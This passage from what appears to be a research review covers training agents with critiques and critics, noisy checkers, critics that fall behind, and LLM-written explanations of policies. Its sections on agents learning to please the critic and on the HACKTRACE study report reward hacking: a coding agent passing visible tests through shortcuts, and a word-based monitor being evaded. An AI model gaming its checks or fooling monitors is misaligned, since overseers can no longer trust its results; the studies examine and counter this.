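| Generic feedback | 53.1% | +3.0 |
| Correct answer only | 48.7% | −1.4 |

Giving the learner only the answer hurt its performance. The researchers suggest that it jumped to the given result without correcting its derivation, and so learned to state answers instead of working them out. A leaked answer is therefore a poor explanation for this gain, although the critique-only version may still have leaked something, because the critic had the answer when it wrote the critique.

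Generic feedback produced two-thirds of the gain. Specific feedback added about 1.5 points, which is more than the usual difference of about 0.5 between runs, but not by much. With generic feedback, the learner presumably still started its rewrite at the last error the critic had found. If so, much of the gain came from locating the error and letting the learner try again from there.

The teacher's scores also show that words and denser numbers are not entirely separate explanations. The critique reached the learner as numbers, but the quality of those numbers depended on the teacher having the words. At 132 points where a learner had gone wrong, the researchers compared the teacher's scores for a passage that continued the error and one that corrected it. The scores favoured the correction by only 0.24 per token without the critique, and by 1.47 with it.

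### Criticism from the learner itself

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation*, used no stronger model. They started from SDPO, whose feedback normally includes a successful answer from the same group of attempts. When they allowed only one attempt per question, the model had no such answer, only the feedback on its own failure. SDPO's results on a task of labelling financial terms dropped substantially.

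The researchers then had the learner write a reflection on each failure, giving the likely cause and the correction, and keep a list of lessons from earlier failures. The learner still saw no successful answers, but it did better than SDPO with eight attempts per question. Neither a stronger critic nor additional attempts can explain this. The raw feedback already showed that the attempt had failed, so the explanation seems to have helped.

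Their full method, RESD, also stores successful answers when they occur. On a programming task that the model almost never solved at first, RESD solved 35.8% of separate test problems, compared with 0.6% for a version of SDPO. The stored answers may account for part of that difference. Zhang and colleagues did not report a test with reflections on unrelated failures, which would have shown whether the diagnosis had to be right.

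### One number, three categories or a description

*Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) directly compares words with numbers in imitation learning, in which a policy copies recorded behaviour instead of learning by trial and error. The learners were simulated robots, a car and an agent in a maze. Each had a small set of expert recordings and a larger set of mixed quality.

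A rule-based program described every recorded action in three phrases, covering how far the task had progressed, whether the action was good, and how the movement should change. A small language model learned to predict these descriptions from the situation and the action. The researchers then froze it and used it to train the policy with the additional loss

$$L=\max\big(0,\;\ell(\hat a)-\ell(a^E)\big)$$

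Here ℓ(a) is the language model's error in predicting the description of the expert's action when given action a as input. The loss is positive when the policy's action â fits that description less well than the expert's action aᴱ. Training passes this error back through the language model into the policy, so a small network that can't process text can still learn from it without a separate reward, provided suitable recordings are available.

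Two control versions reduced the same descriptions to a single number or to three categories. The table gives success rates averaged over the eight tasks, with five runs for each. (A diffusion policy produces an action by gradually removing noise from a random one.)

| Signal added to the expert recordings | Ordinary network | Diffusion policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.8% | 79.1% |
| One number | 73.3% | 78.0% |
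| Three categories | 74.2% | 79.3% |
| Full description | 79.2% | 82.6% |

Replacing the words with a single number preserved little of the benefit. The advantage of words over categories is harder to explain, because Yang and colleagues state that the categories encode the same information. They think the wording captures finer distinctions, but with the ordinary network, more than half of the words' average lead over categories comes from one task, hammering a nail.

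The researchers examined the descriptions more closely on a task of putting a lid on a box. The ordinary network succeeded 54.8% of the time without descriptions and 80.4% with them. Shuffling the descriptions among the recordings, which kept their style but destroyed their meaning, reduced success to 55.6%, so the content was essential. Leaving out the verdict on each action lowered success by only 0.8 points, while leaving out the advice on movement lowered it by 14.8. Results varied by 5 to 15 points between runs, so even the larger drop is uncertain, and the diffusion policy did not show the same pattern.

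When OpenAI's language model o4-mini wrote the descriptions instead of the rule-based program, success was 55.2%, no better than with shuffled descriptions. o4-mini agreed with the program on 46.1% of the verdicts but only 18.8% of the movement advice, which was the most useful part of the criticism on this task. Shortening o4-mini's text raised success to 63.4%.

### Gains that disappeared on new problems

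Some gains from feedback disappear when the model is tested on problems it did not train on. SDPO's best-known result came from programming problems that the model had also trained on, and only the hidden tests were new. *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) split the same collection in half, trained on one half and tested on the other. The table shows the change in accuracy after 200 training steps, in percentage points, averaged over four runs.

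| Model | SDPO, training problems with hidden tests | SDPO, new problems | GRPO, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | +18.4 | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | +17.2 | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion | +16.7 | −9.9 | +2.6 |

The original finding held under its own conditions, with SDPO ahead of GRPO on the training problems after 80 steps. But what SDPO learned didn't help with other problems, and its solutions were less varied than GRPO's. With longer training, both Qwen models did better with GRPO even on the training problems.

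Science questions and tool use showed a similar pattern. The two methods scored about the same on the subject they were trained on, with 66.1% for SDPO and 67.0% for GRPO. But after training on one of four sciences, SDPO lowered average accuracy in the other areas by 7.1 to 16.6 points, while GRPO raised it slightly.

Adhinarta and colleagues also examined OPSD, a related method whose teacher sees a reference solution to a maths problem. In the original experiments, the teacher also used Qwen3's thinking mode, in which the model reasons at length before it answers, but the learner did not. To separate the effect of the solution from that of thinking mode, they gave the teacher the right solution, no solution, or the solution to a different problem. The table shows the 8-billion-parameter learner's average score on three maths contests with thinking mode off. Its average before training was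 19.3%.

| What the teacher saw | Teacher with thinking mode | Teacher without it |
|---|---|---|
| The right solution | 33.1% | 19.5% |
| No solution | 44.6% | 20.4% |
| The solution to a different problem | 33.2% | 19.1% |

The right solution was no more useful than a wrong one, and with a thinking teacher it was worse than no solution. Almost all of the gain came from thinking mode. The learners' answers became several times longer and often contained a stray end-of-thinking marker, so the learners had apparently learned to think at length in a mode meant for direct answers.

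These results don't show that written criticism is useless. The researchers withheld or shuffled solutions, not critiques, and only for OPSD. SDPO's training did include error messages, but the researchers did not vary them in the new test. RLTF-SD also differs from both methods, because it uses the true reward to choose which second attempts to reinforce. The results do show that studies of criticism need new test problems and a shuffled control, and few have both.

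### A better teacher and a learner that doesn't improve

Feedback that helps a model while the model is reading it may not help in training. In *Why Does Feedback-Augmented Self-Distillation Fail to Improve Retrieval-Interleaved Search Agents?*, Yang, Meng and Wen (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search engine. The feedback was a successful attempt at the same question. The model often did better with this feedback than without it, but training failed to transfer the advantage, and the success rate stayed near zero for much of the run.

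The model had fallen into fixed patterns of reasoning and searching that had little to do with the question. The researchers suggest that the successful attempt lets the teacher act as though it had already found the evidence, while the learner still has to search for it. Making the teacher change more slowly helped, and the average score over seven benchmarks rose from 11.4% before training to 20.6%. But GRPO reached 34.8% using only the reward.

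Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026) prove in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* that a better teacher can make the learner worse even under ideal conditions. Their counterexample has three actions, which for the courier could be going round the flower bed (worth 1 to the owner), staying put (0.5) and crossing the bed (0). Suppose the robot reads a complaint about its idleness. The last two columns show the change in each action's probability per unit of step size for a small update.

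| Action | Value | Probability without feedback | With feedback | SDPO's update | DistIL's update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes round | 1 | 0.05 | 0.30 | +0.13 | +0.25 |
| Stays put | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 | −0.64 | −0.40 |
| Crosses | 0 | 0.50 | 0.65 | +0.52 | +0.15 |
| Average value | | 0.275 | 0.325 | −0.19 | +0.05 |

The robot does better on average with the complaint than without it. But SDPO's objective depends on the ratio between an action's probabilities with and without the complaint, and staying put is nine times as likely without it. The update therefore moves probability away from staying put very quickly. Most of that probability goes to crossing, which was already common, and the average value falls.

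SDPO's second weakness is that it corrects each token separately. If the feedback changes the robot's choice at the edge of the flower bed, SDPO doesn't trace that change back to the earlier turn that led there. In a two-step example, Agrawal and colleagues show that such local corrections leave the average reward at 1/3, while corrections that take later steps into account reach 2/5.

Their alternative, DistIL, minimises the cross-entropy

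$$-\sum_a \pi_T(a\mid s)\,\log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

where π_T is the model with feedback and π_θ the model without it. It also adds a term that passes later disagreements back to earlier choices. For a small enough step of size η, the average reward changes by about ηΔ, where Δ is the teacher's lead over the learner. In the table, Δ is 0.05. The proof assumes an idealised form of update, a fixed set of situations, and a learner that is able to move in the teacher's direction.

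In tests on four sciences, DistIL averaged 76.1% with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, compared with 73.0% for SDPO and 71.1% for the better version of GRPO. On very hard maths problems, where the feedback was a full solution, GRPO learned nothing because no attempt succeeded. DistIL raised the same model's average on five other maths benchmarks from 66.4% to 68.0%, and a 4-billion-parameter model's from 55.8% to 58.5%. On programming, DistIL scored 48.2%, compared with 46.7% for SDPO and 40.5% for GRPO. That test followed SDPO's set-up, so it is not evidence about new problems.

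The maths benchmarks show that learning from feedback can carry over to new problems, though the gains are small. The study had no version with missing or shuffled solutions, so it doesn't show that the content of the feedback was responsible. The choice of objective may also matter less than the proof suggests. For a fixed teacher, DistIL's cross-entropy gives the same correction at each token as the forward KL divergence, which Adhinarta and colleagues used, with some clipping, for OPSD. Yet on all four Qwen3 models, OPSD's updates pointed away from the direction that would have raised the reward on new problems. Perhaps the term for later disagreements makes the difference, or the proof's assumptions don't hold in practice.

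### What a penalty leaves out

Suppose the courier's critic writes, "You drove over the tulips at step 3; go round by the gate." Deducting 4 points at step 3 tells the robot that it made a mistake, where, and how serious it was, but leaves out the advice to go round by the gate. The update makes driving forward less likely and divides the freed probability among left, right and back according to how likely the robot already was to choose each. The robot still has to find out by trial and error which of them leads to the gate.

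Words help more when there are more alternatives to the wrong step. In the counting argument for Critique-GRPO, locating each error cut the search from 1,024 tries to 20, and supplying the fix as well cut it to 5. A penalty on the step containing the error would therefore bring most of the saving, which fits with generic feedback keeping two-thirds of CriticOPD's gain. A robot arm can move in countless ways, so knowing that one movement was wrong does little to identify the right one. That may be why advice on movement mattered so much in the task with the box.

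Numbers can preserve the critic's suggested fix if every possible action gets its own number. RICL's estimates for the courier were negative for driving on and positive for turning aside, so the update would favour the suggested alternative. A bonus for following the critic's advice, as in the cyber-defence experiment, has a similar effect. Both methods also train the agent to follow bad advice. On the box task, o4-mini's movement advice matched the reference less than a fifth of the time. With a critic like that, it may be safer to discard the fix and keep only the penalty.

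## What happens when the critic is wrong, out of date or exploited?

A critic can make mistakes from the start, become outdated as the agent changes, or have a blind spot that the agent learns to exploit. These failures look different in the training record and need different fixes.

### How many wrong verdicts training can survive

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed the simplest case, in which a checker's verdict of 1 or 0 is the whole reward and its errors are random. The checker rewards a bad answer with probability δ_FP (an undeserved reward) and fails to reward a good one with probability δ_FN (a withheld reward). Their analysis turns on the quantity

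$$J = 1-\delta_{FP}-\delta_{FN}$$

which is the chance that a good answer earns the reward minus the chance that a bad one does. If p is the probability that the model gives a bad answer, GRPO changes it at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,\big[p(1-p)\big]^2$$

where η is the learning rate and σ(p) the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. If the two error rates add up to less than 1, bad answers die out. If they add up to exactly 1, the model drifts, and if they add up to more, training makes it worse. As long as J is positive, errors only slow learning down. With J = 0.5, training takes roughly twice as many steps.

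To test this, the researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly reversed some of the test results. The model solved 12.8% of separate problems before training. The figures are averages over five runs.

| Undeserved rewards | Withheld rewards | J | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
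| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The direction clearly changes at J = 0. But the runs ended after 1,410 steps, so they can't show whether the noisy ones would eventually have caught up.

For a critic that penalises faults, an undeserved reward is a miss, because a faulty attempt keeps points it should have lost, and a withheld reward is a false alarm. In the courier example, J is d − q, so the condition is only that the critic flags faulty trips more often than acceptable ones. That isn't enough when the penalty has to compete with a task reward. The worse critic in that example had a J of 0.4, but no penalty weight made it useful.

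A language model used as a checker can have a J well above zero and still be far from perfect. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a study in which a language model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to MATH500 problems and rejected 16.2% of right ones, which gives a J of about 0.5. A rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones, for a J of about 0.9.

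Some models tolerate a lot of random error in their rewards. In one study in the survey, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 72.0% on MATH500 after training with the rewards for 40% of the questions reversed, compared with 75.9% after training without errors. But an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model collapsed with 30% reversed, even though J is still 0.4 at that error rate. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports results from several model families that fit the prediction of slower learning. It also cites evidence that Qwen models can improve even on incorrect rewards, so experiments with Qwen may make training look more robust than it is.

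Errors can also lower the final result when training includes a KL penalty, a common extra term that pulls the policy back towards its starting version. Training settles where this pull balances the reward, and that point depends on J, so a noisier checker leaves the model with more bad answers however long it trains. The penalty also prevents total collapse when J is negative, but Rad and colleagues stress that it can't make a misleading checker useful.

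A misleading critic is hard to detect from the reward curve. In the last row of the table, the share of answers that earned a reward should have risen from about 59% to 60% while the model lost nearly all its ability. Flat or falling performance on an independent test is a better warning sign. It is best to estimate J before spending much on training, by comparing the critic's verdicts with trusted ones. For a critic like the courier's worse one, 100 faulty and 100 acceptable attempts would be enough to estimate J to within about 0.13. If J isn't clearly positive, the critic needs better evidence or instructions, because more training won't help.

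### Misses, false alarms and doubtful cases

In the two rows with J = 0.3, the model learned more when the checker only withheld deserved rewards than when it only gave undeserved ones. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) found the same pattern at lower error rates. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO averaged 48.4% over six benchmarks with a clean checker, 47.8% when the checker withheld 10% of deserved rewards, and 46.8% when it rewarded 10% of wrong answers.

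A likely reason is that the Python model failed most of the time. At the start, 87% of its answers were bad, so with a checker that rewarded 70% of bad answers, only about 17% of the rewarded answers would have been good. The checker that withheld 70% of rewards rewarded very few answers, but all of them were good. The formula therefore predicts stronger updates from the second checker at this stage.

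Rad and colleagues' result fits the early stage of learning, where their model still was. They present it as support for their theory of the final stage, but once most answers are good, that theory predicts the opposite and favours the checker that never withholds a reward. For a critic that penalises faults, the formula implies that misses matter most while faults are common, and false alarms matter most once faults are rare.

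Two studies from 2024 had already studied these errors in agents that act in games and simulations. In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave agents extra rewards when a vision language model judged that their behaviour matched a written instruction. The agents did worse than plain PPO in all three games. In Minigrid, a grid world with long tasks, they scored 12.4 or 19.4 depending on the reward model, compared with 24.9 for PPO and 55.5 for PPO with a novelty bonus. The reward models often rewarded behaviour that did not fulfil the instruction, such as doing half of it or doing its parts in the wrong order.

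The researchers tested which error caused the damage by starting from a perfect reward signal and either removing some of the rewards or adding small ones in the wrong places. The added rewards did more harm. Their theoretical explanation is that overestimating how promising a situation is weakens the guarantee on the final policy, while underestimating it doesn't.

Their remedy gives a reward only once, only above a high confidence threshold, and gives less for instructions that the model marks as fulfilled very often. This mostly limited the harm. It raised the lower Minigrid score from 12.4 to 37.5, and to 57.7 when combined with the novelty bonus, but the bonus alone had reached 55.5. In Crafter, a survival game, the best combination scored 13.1 and the novelty bonus alone scored 19.7. The language-based rewards clearly improved results only in *Montezuma's Revenge*, a hard Atari game.

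In *Navigating Noisy Feedback*, Lin, Shi and colleagues (2024) aimed for a neutral reward when the language model was unsure. They asked the model several times which of two successive situations was closer to the goal, and used the answers to learn a potential for reward shaping. If the answers split evenly, the two situations get about the same potential and the reward approaches zero.

In a simulated test, an agent trained on ten answers for each pair became nearly optimal, even though each answer was right only 60% of the time. The simulation made the errors independent, so ten such answers have a correct majority 63% of the time, a tie 20% of the time and a wrong majority 17% of the time. When one real model answers repeatedly, its errors may not be independent. Still, agents trained faster with five answers from Mixtral, a fairly weak model, than with one.

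Both studies support giving no bonus in doubtful cases, but they have conflicting implications for penalties. Deducting nothing when the critic is unsure lets some faults through, and a missed fault is equivalent to the undeserved reward that did more damage. In GRPO, it can also favour the doubtful attempt. Suppose four attempts earn the same task reward, and the critic clears one, deducts 4 points from each of two, and is unsure about the last. With no deduction, the doubtful attempt ends up 2 points above the average, so training strengthens it. Deducting the average of the other three deductions, 2.67 points, gives it an advantage of 0. AREW gets the same effect more simply, because its zero for an abstention goes directly into the advantage.

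Bonuses and penalties are comparable only up to a point. A mistaken bonus can attract an agent to behaviour that the task never rewarded. Huang and colleagues' agents, for example, earned rewards for falling off cliffs. A critic that only deducts points can't cause that particular problem, and if it fails to penalise something it should, the task reward just stays as it was.

### A critic that falls behind the agent

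The estimate of J can go out of date because the critic's error rates may change as the agent changes. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. If its false alarm rate stayed at 20%, J would fall from 0.48 to −0.03, and a critic that passed its test before training would be slightly misleading by the end. The same checker rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter, so an agent that moves on to harder problems may also meet more false alarms. Few studies have directly measured a critic's errors during a training run, so these figures only suggest what happens there.

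*No More Stale Feedback*, published at the ACL conference in July 2026, shows that an agent's faults change during training. The researchers collected failed attempts from early, middle and late versions of an agent and had Gemini 2.5 Pro diagnose each one. Early failures often involved mistakes in basic use of the environment, while later ones involved poor planning or subtle reasoning errors. A critic suited to the early failures may be of little use on the later ones.

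Their method, ECHO, trains the critic along with the policy. The policy makes one attempt, which receives a score s₀. The critic reads the attempt and its score and writes eight critiques, and the policy retries the task once with each. GRPO then updates both models. The policy learns from the scores of the retries, and the critic learns from how much each critique improved the score:

$$r_{\text{critic}} = \ln\frac{1-s_0+0.1}{1-s_1+0.1}$$

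Here s₁ is the score of the retry. An improvement from 0.10 to 0.15 gives the critic a reward of 0.05, while one from 0.90 to 0.95 gives it 0.29. This reward therefore encourages the critic to look for the small faults that remain in good attempts, and it penalises advice that makes an attempt worse.

The table gives scores for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy with a critic of the same size. SciWorld is a set of simulated science experiments, and DeepSearch consists of questions that need a search engine.

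| Method | WebShop | AlfWorld | SciWorld | DeepSearch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no critic | 82.4 | 87.5 | 79.1 | 33.3 | 70.6 |
| ECHO with a frozen critic | 83.6 | 85.8 | 68.6 | 40.3 | 69.5 |
| ECHO | 90.0 | 91.3 | 82.9 | 47.3 | 77.9 |

ECHO scored 7.3 points higher than GRPO on average, and 4.9 points higher with a 7-billion-parameter model. With a frozen critic, its average was slightly below GRPO's for both models, with a large drop on SciWorld. The researchers suggest that the policy followed the critic's stale advice too closely.

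This comparison may overstate the effect of staleness. The frozen critic seems to have been the original 4-billion-parameter model, with no training as a critic. Some of the 8.3-point gap between the last two rows would then come from training the critic, rather than from keeping it up to date with the policy. A critic trained for half the run and then frozen would have been a better test. The WebShop training curve still fits the staleness explanation, because the run with the frozen critic started well and slowed later.

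A retry can succeed by luck, so the researchers compared guided retries with plain resampling, which makes the same number of new attempts without a critique. The table shows the average improvement over the first attempt, in points.

| Stage of training | WebShop, guided | WebShop, plain | SciWorld, guided | SciWorld, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | +6.54 | +0.81 | +2.82 | +0.32 |
| Middle | +5.42 | +0.59 | +3.65 | +0.43 |
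| Late | +7.54 | +0.23 | +3.78 | +0.34 |

Extra attempts alone explain very little of the improvement. The critiques also became more specific. On WebShop, the share of critiques that pointed to a precise error rose from 13% to 42%, and the share of retries that fixed the problem named in the critique rose from 75% to 95%.

The same comparison can test whether the critic is out of date. If guided retries stop doing better than plain ones during training, the critic is no longer helping. If the policy can't process text, as with a small driving network, the owner would have to estimate J again on recent attempts instead.

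*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) provides a fairer test of keeping the critic up to date, because its fixed critic was trained first. The paper starts from the observation that good advice is useless to a model that can't carry it out. In its tests, a judge gave higher ratings to critiques from larger critics, but those critiques did not reliably lead to better revisions by the same model.

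One method trains the critic for a particular learner. A judge model reads the first answer, the critique and the revision together, and gives a high score only if the critique names a real weakness, the learner acts on it, and that aspect of the answer improves. The learner then trains to prefer its successful revisions to its first answers. This method uses preference pairs instead of a penalty, but it raises the same question of whether the critic keeps up with the learner.

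| How the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 learner was trained | WritingBench score |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.33 |
| With an untrained critic of 120 billion parameters | 75.41 |
| With a trained 8-billion-parameter critic, then fixed | 75.96 |
| With critic and learner trained in turn, three rounds | 76.72 |

Training with a fixed critic gave a gain of 3.63 points, and updating the critic added another 0.76. Some of that extra gain may have come from the fresh revisions that training in rounds also gave the learner. People who compared answers to 50 prompts did prefer the version trained in rounds, by 36 to 5 with 8 ties. Matching the critic to its learner mattered about as much as updating it. Critics trained for smaller models, with 3 billion and 4 billion parameters, gave gains of 2.29 and 2.75 points respectively.

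This study also includes a shuffled control, which most others lack. Before the learner was trained, revising an answer with the trained critic's feedback improved the score by 2.78 points. Revising with no critique improved it by 0.97, with generic advice by 1.01, and with a critique of a different answer (the shuffled control) by 0.55. Most of the improvement therefore came from the content of the critique.

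Training the critic can't correct a fault in the reward it learns from. ECHO acknowledges that its critic and policy both depend on the same external reward. If the critic were trained on the courier robot's original reward, it would only get better at sending the robot across the flower bed.

### An agent that learns to please the critic

Training strengthens whatever the judge rewards. An agent can therefore learn to satisfy a critic without behaving any better.

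The effect of a critic's errors depends more on their pattern than on their number. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models on arithmetic problems and built different kinds of error into the checker. Random errors delayed learning but hardly changed the final result. The same was true when the checker always rejected certain correct answers, because the models learned to avoid the form of answer it rejected.

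Systematic undeserved rewards were much more harmful. In some runs accuracy levelled off too early, and in others it collapsed. By about step 50, one checker was approving nearly all wrong answers, because the model had learned to give the kind it accepted. In the worst case, accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker. The checker's initial error rate did not predict these failures. Accuracy could collapse even when that rate was very low and an estimate of J made before training would have looked excellent.

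A lasting blind spot is dangerous when the agent can learn to produce the error more often, but it is not always disastrous. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained models on real test suites that accept some wrong programs. The errors persisted and always favoured the model, but the share of wrongly rewarded programs stayed flat during training, and the effect on new problems was limited.

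The sign of exploitation during training is that the critic's reward keeps rising while an independent measure of good behaviour levels off or falls. Egashira and colleagues could track both because they knew every correct answer. When the answers aren't known, the owner has to check a sample of recent attempts using a more reliable method than the critic, and the sample must include attempts that the critic approved. RLAC's validator wouldn't be enough, because it checks only the faults that the critic reports.

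Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, tested a penalty against this kind of behaviour in programming. Their 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 agent earned 1 point if its program passed a set of visible tests, and some programs passed without solving the problem. The researchers trained it with GRPO on the reward

$$R-\lambda\psi$$

where R is the result of the visible tests and ψ, between 0 and 1, is a monitor's score for how much the attempt looks like a shortcut. The monitor is a classifier that reads the agent's internal activity while it writes code. It doesn't write criticism, so the study is evidence about penalties, not about what an LLM critic's words contribute.

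The penalty worked well when it was large enough. With λ at 2 or 10, about 16–17% of attempts were honest solutions that also passed a hidden set of tests, compared with 3–6% without the penalty. Shortcuts fell from 82–91% of passing programs to 1–5%. The next table shows the effect of λ in one training setting, on problems the agent had not trained on.

| λ | Shortcuts, % of passing programs | Honest passes, % of attempts | Honest and correct on hidden tests, % of attempts |
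|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.6 | 8.2 | 5.8 |
| 0.5 | 81.3 | 9.5 | 5.8 |
| 1 | 29.8 | 23.1 | 13.8 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 27.4 | 15.6 |

The threshold follows from the reward. A shortcut that passes the visible tests earns 1 − λψ, and an honest failure earns about 0. With λ = 0.5, a shortcut earns 0.5 even when the monitor is certain about it, so taking the shortcut is still the best option on problems that the agent can't yet solve. A clearly detected shortcut earns less than an honest failure only if λ is above 1. With λ = 1, the two earn nearly the same reward, and cheating disappeared after much longer training.

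A weight of 10 is risky with a poor monitor, because an honest, passing program with a suspicion score of 0.1 would earn nothing. This monitor was accurate enough. About 98% of the time, it gave a shortcut a higher suspicion score than an honest attempt at the same problem, and it remained accurate as the agent changed over the 120 training steps.

The shortcuts were common only because the prompts permitted them. With a neutral prompt, they appeared in 0.9% of attempts. The study therefore shows how to suppress shortcuts that an agent is already learning, but gives no estimate of how often agents learn them on their own.

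At least one monitor failed when used as a penalty. When a simple classifier based on the words in the code supplied ψ, the rate at which it ranked shortcuts above honest programs fell from 96% to 14% within 240 steps, below the 50% expected from guessing. Shortcuts rose again to 46% of passing programs in training. Jiang and colleagues' own monitor, which played no part in that run, still flagged 96% of those shortcuts.

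A second monitor that never affects the reward can reveal that the first has failed. It needs to make different mistakes from the first, and another language model may not be different enough. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models used as judges shared so many errors that their nine votes were equivalent to about two independent ones.

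## What can people read, and does it describe what the agent learned?

The courier robot's owner may have notes that the critic wrote during training, such as "drove over the tulips at step 3". The owner may also have a post-hoc explanation of the finished robot, written by a language model, such as "it takes the long route to avoid the flowers". The notes record what the robot was penalised for. The explanation is a claim about the robot's policy, and it can be wrong even if it fits every trip the owner has watched.

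### Explaining a policy through a simpler copy

A language model can't read a policy off a neural network's parameters, so Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, give it a readable copy instead. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action, to imitate the agent. The training data include situations that the tree itself gets into, so that it also learns what the agent would do there.
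2. For the action to be explained, follow the tree from the top and keep only the questions on that path.
3. Put the path into a prompt as text, with a description of the environment and a few examples, and ask a language model for an explanation.

For the courier, the path might be "Carrying a parcel? Yes. Flowers ahead? Yes. Turn left."

The researchers tested this in a simulated search-and-rescue task, where an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. They programmed the agents by hand, so they knew the true reason for each action. Some agents cleared rubble or treated victims as soon as they found them, while others explored every room first. In some situations both types take the same next step, so a reader can't tell from that step which strategy the agent is following.

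GPT-4 tended to assume that the agent was rescuing people as soon as possible. In 20 ambiguous cases where the agent was exploring first, GPT-4 named the right strategy 90% of the time when given the path from the tree. It got none right when given examples of the agent's behaviour instead, or no information about the behaviour. Even with the path, it identified the agent's exact goal in only 35% of these cases.

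The researchers then asked 29 people to predict an agent's next action before and after reading an explanation. With explanations based on the tree, the odds of a correct prediction were about 4 times as high as with no explanation, and 14 times as high as with explanations based on examples of behaviour. The explanations based on examples therefore seem to have been worse than none. People predicted about as well with the tree-based explanations as with ones written by a human expert.

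But they didn't rate the tree-based explanations as more helpful than the misleading ones. In interviews, some said they noticed that an explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy but accepted it because it could have been true of a different agent. Participants also couldn't reliably pick out invented facts. So asking people which explanation they like is a poor way to find out which one is accurate.

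*Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier version of the method. In that study, 32 people liked the method's explanations at least as much as an expert's, whereas the people in the 2025 study preferred the expert's. In the earlier study, five people could also ask follow-up questions, which they found useful mainly when the agent behaved badly. In one published conversation, the user asked why the medic had ignored a victim. GPT-4 replied that either the victim was missing from the observation or the medic hadn't taken the victim into account. GPT-4 couldn't tell which, because the tree contains only rules that the agent may have used.

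### Summaries of many attempts

*From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) presents SySLLM, which summarises many attempts at once, because an explanation of one action doesn't show how an agent behaves in general. A program turns each observation and action into a sentence, such as "The agent is facing a locked door". GPT-4 Turbo takes these records and a description of the task, and generates several candidate summaries of the agent's strategy. For grid-world agents, the records cover 50 attempts. If the records are too long for one prompt, the model summarises them in parts and then summarises those summaries. Finally, the program picks a candidate that is neither the closest to the average of the group nor the furthest from it.

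To check the summaries, graduate students with experience in reinforcement learning watched a two-minute video of each agent and wrote their own. SySLLM's summaries covered 84.0% of the points in the experts' summaries on average, and the experts' judgements supported 83.9% of its claims, with partial matches counting as half. The paper describes both figures as consistently above 80%, but coverage was 68.7% for one of the eight agents tested. All the experts rejected one invented claim, that an agent often checked for walls in neighbouring squares.

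In a larger study with 192 participants, 75.5% preferred SySLLM's text to a video of selected highlights. But those who read the text were not significantly better at matching a summary to the right agent out of three than those who watched the highlights. For one agent, the readers were more confident but not significantly more accurate.

One participant liked the text summary because it explained why the agent made turns that seemed random in the video. However, GPT-4 Turbo was given only the agent's observations, actions and rewards, so it must have inferred any reason it gave. For example, its summary of an agent that avoided lava credited the agent with "awareness of environmental hazards". These records can show that the agent stayed away from lava, but not that it had learned anything about hazards. The experts couldn't confirm that it had either, because they had only watched its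 behaviour.

### Explanations based on measurements

Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TalkToAgent*, reduce the guesswork by having the language model call tools that examine the trained policy. One model reads the user's question and chooses a tool, and another explains the result. Three more write, check and repair any code that is needed. The tools answer three types of question:

- **Which inputs influenced this action?** A standard method called DeepSHAP divides the network's output among its inputs.
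- **What does the agent stand to gain?** A simulator runs the policy forward and separates the expected reward by source and by time.
- **What if it had acted differently?** The simulator replays the attempt with other actions, or with a different policy that the language model has written as code.

The last question can be quite vague. If a user asks for more cautious behaviour, the program replaces the recorded actions aₜ with smoother ones:

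$$a'_t = a'_{t-1} + \alpha\,(a_t - a'_{t-1})$$

With α = 0.3, each new action moves 30% of the way from the previous action to the recorded one. The simulator then shows what would have followed.

The test case was an agent that controls two pumps to keep the water in connected tanks at set levels. GPT-4.1 chose the right type of tool for 97.5% of 90 questions when its prompt included examples, and for 96.6% without them. The smallest model tested scored 88.7% with examples and 85.0% without. These figures don't measure whether the final explanations were right. The researchers judged those informally on a few examples and did not run a user study.

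### Training a model to explain

A language model can also be trained to write better explanations. *Translate Policy to Language* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) treats an explanation as good if it lets a reader work out what the agent did. The explanation model is given the situation but not the agent's action, and has to write reasoning that leads to that action. Three other language models read the reasoning and estimate how likely each possible action is. The explanation model earns more reward when they rate the agent's actual action as likely, with separate rewards for individual sentences. Because these estimates are noisy, another model learns the pattern in them and supplies the rewards.

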